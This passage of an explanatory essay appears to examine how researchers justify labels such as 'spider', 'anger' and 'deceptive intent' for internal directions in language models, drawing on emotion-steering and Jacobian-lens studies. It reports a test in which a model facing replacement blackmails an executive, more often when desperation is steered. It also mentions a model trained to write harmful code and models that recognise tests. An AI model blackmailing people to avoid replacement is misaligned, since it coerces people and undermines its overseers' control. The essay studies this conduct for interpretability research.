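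The comparison shows that the labels are only partly specific. A correlation of 0.86 with the wrong trait means that some of these directions may track bad behaviour in general. The researchers measured how malicious another language model judged the answers to be, and "evil" is a strong word for that. They found the direction by instructing the model to behave badly, so "plays a villain" might be an equally good label. The two labels imply different behaviour in a task that gives the model no part to play.

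In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and derived a direction for each emotion from the model's internal activity. They then tested the directions on different material. When a user reported taking a painkiller and asked for advice, activity along the direction for fear increased as the dose rose to dangerous levels. Only a number in the message had changed, so a detector for frightening words would not have responded this way.

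Interventions also supported the labels. In one test, the model acted as a company's e-mail assistant, learned that it was about to be replaced, and discovered that the executive responsible was having an affair. Adding the direction for desperation made the model resort to blackmail more often. Adding the direction for anger at moderate strength had a similar effect, but at high strength the model revealed the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the affair as a threat. Angry people sometimes hurt others at their own expense, so the label "anger" makes sense of this odd result in a way that a label such as "aggressive language" would not.

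These experiments justify saying that the model has a representation of anger that affects what it does, but not that the model is angry. The representation can be active because a character in a story is angry, and the researchers say their findings do not imply that the model feels anything.

### Words that a model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, avoids one source of error because researchers do not have to choose the labels. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced the method. For each word or word piece in a model's vocabulary, it finds the direction in a layer that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later in the text.

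The researchers calculate how a tiny change in a layer's activity would alter the final layer at the same and later positions. They average the results over 1,000 passages because a direction might lead to "spider" in one passage for reasons that have nothing to do with spiders. If a small push in some direction raises the score for "spider" by three times the size of the push in one passage, by the size of the push in another and by twice its size in a third, its average effect is 2. The method has no dictionary size to choose and no random seed.

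The better evidence for these labels comes from cases in which the word never appears, because the researchers defined the directions by their effect on which words the model says. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of activity along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and changed nothing else. If the activity was 5 along "spider" and 1 along "ant", for example, it became 1 and 5. The model then answered 6.

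This is the deliberate error that Harding's misrepresentation condition requires. The altered state is wrong about which animal spins webs, and the wrong answer is the one the label "ant" predicts. Across 50 questions of this type, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

A simpler explanation would be that the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8", so that the swap inserts the answer itself. If so, swapping "spider" for "ant" should work in the same layers as swapping "8" for "6". But the animal swap worked in earlier layers, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the answer.

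The researchers also tested whether one change has consistent effects on different tasks. After they replaced "France" with "China", the model answered questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps put the predicted answer first. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, so the label "China" is well supported, but the evidence for labels on number words is much weaker.

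### Information that the model does not use

A further experiment shows that a model can contain information that has little effect on its answers. For 90 questions, Gurnee and colleagues derived a direction for the unspoken step without the J-lens, by comparing average activity as in the work on traits. They split each direction into a part that J-lens directions could account for and a remainder. The J-lens part contained only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from affecting the J-lens part. Most of a direction that researchers derive from averages may therefore have little effect on the behaviour they want to explain.

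Whether a model uses a representation also depends on the task. When the model read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens regardless of what it had to do next. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted.

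So this activity represents the language of the passage when the model names that language or reasons about it, but something else must guide the continuation. A researcher who tested only the continuation would have concluded that the feature did nothing, and one who tested only the questions might have thought it was the model's only record of the language.

### Agreement between separately trained networks

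A feature that develops in separately trained networks is less likely to be an accident of one set of starting weights. Individual units rarely recur this way. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random seeds and found that only 1 to 5% of units had a counterpart in the other copies that responded to the same inputs. Green would have expected this result, and it is one reason researchers now label directions instead of individual units.

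Haiku, Sonnet and Opus all come from Anthropic, so their agreement about the J-lens is limited support. An outside test is more informative. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a commentary by Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how language models work internally. His group applied the J-lens to Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B.

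Nanda considers the core claims confirmed. Swaps changed what Qwen reported in the expected way, but only weakly, and results with several languages carried over well. Experiments on rhyme and arithmetic failed, perhaps because Qwen is less capable or because his group made mistakes. Questions with an unstated intermediate step gave an ambiguous result. Swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so the success of swapping the intermediate step may only show that directions such as those for "France" and "Paris" overlap. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy.

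Agreement between networks is limited evidence for a label. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may agree because they picked up the same patterns from it. Two networks with random weights would also agree to some extent, because both respond consistently to single words. A fair test of agreement between trained networks should therefore also report how well untrained ones agree.

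### What the researchers measured and what they called it

Gurnee and colleagues use "global workspace" in their paper's title, a label that implies much more than "spider" does. In a well-known theory of consciousness, a global workspace is a system that makes a small amount of information available to many processes in the brain at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, introduces the findings by comparing them with thoughts that people can describe and control.

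The researchers found that directions tied to words account for less than a tenth of the variance in a layer's activity, and that changing them affects reports and multi-step reasoning more than routine tasks. They say the model lacks some features that the theory attributes to the brain, such as loops that keep a thought active, and they take no position on whether it has experiences.

A label borrowed from a theory has an advantage, because the theory makes predictions that nobody had in mind when choosing the label. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop workspace theory, pointed out that information should enter a workspace all at once or not at all. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model ambiguous material, its early layers represented the ambiguity, while the J-lens directions in later layers quickly settled on one possibility. The theory also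 implies that two tasks should compete for the workspace, and the model did become somewhat worse at arithmetic while holding a concept in mind.

These results support the label, though Dehaene and Naccache do not think the results show the sharp limits found in people. Nanda accepts that the model keeps its intermediate results in a common format, but prefers to call this working memory and leaves the comparison with consciousness open.

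In a model that Anthropic's researchers had trained to write harmful code, the J-lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". This means the model's internal activity inclined it to say those words at some point, but the same words might appear when a model reads a detective story or warns someone about a fraud. To justify the label "intends to deceive", researchers would have to show that the activity is present when the model misleads someone and absent when it only discusses deceit, and that removing it makes the model more honest.

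Removing a feature can also mislead. If a model writes out its reasoning and an intervention stops it from writing the word "fake", everything it writes afterwards may change. Nanda raises this objection to experiments in which a model behaved worse when researchers removed signs that it had recognised a test.

### Five questions to ask about a label

Someone who reads that a network "represents" something can ask:

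1. What did the researchers measure, described without the psychological word?
2. Does the label predict anything about material that played no part in choosing it?
3. If researchers change the activity, does the behaviour change in the specific way the label predicts, and do unrelated abilities stay the same?
4. Would a detector for single words, a random direction or an untrained network do equally well?
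5. Does the feature reappear with another random seed or dictionary size, and in another network?

The label "spider" is well supported on the first three questions. The researchers measured a readiness to say the word, and changing it altered the model's answer about legs. The label is fairly well supported on the fourth, because the word appears in neither the question put to the model nor its answer, and less well on the fifth, given the mixed results with Qwen. "Anger" also passes the tests on new material and behaviour, provided it means a representation of anger and not a mood. The J-lens evidence for "deceptive intent" does not yet satisfy the second question, because a model that had noticed someone else's trick would also be expected to show a readiness to say "trick".
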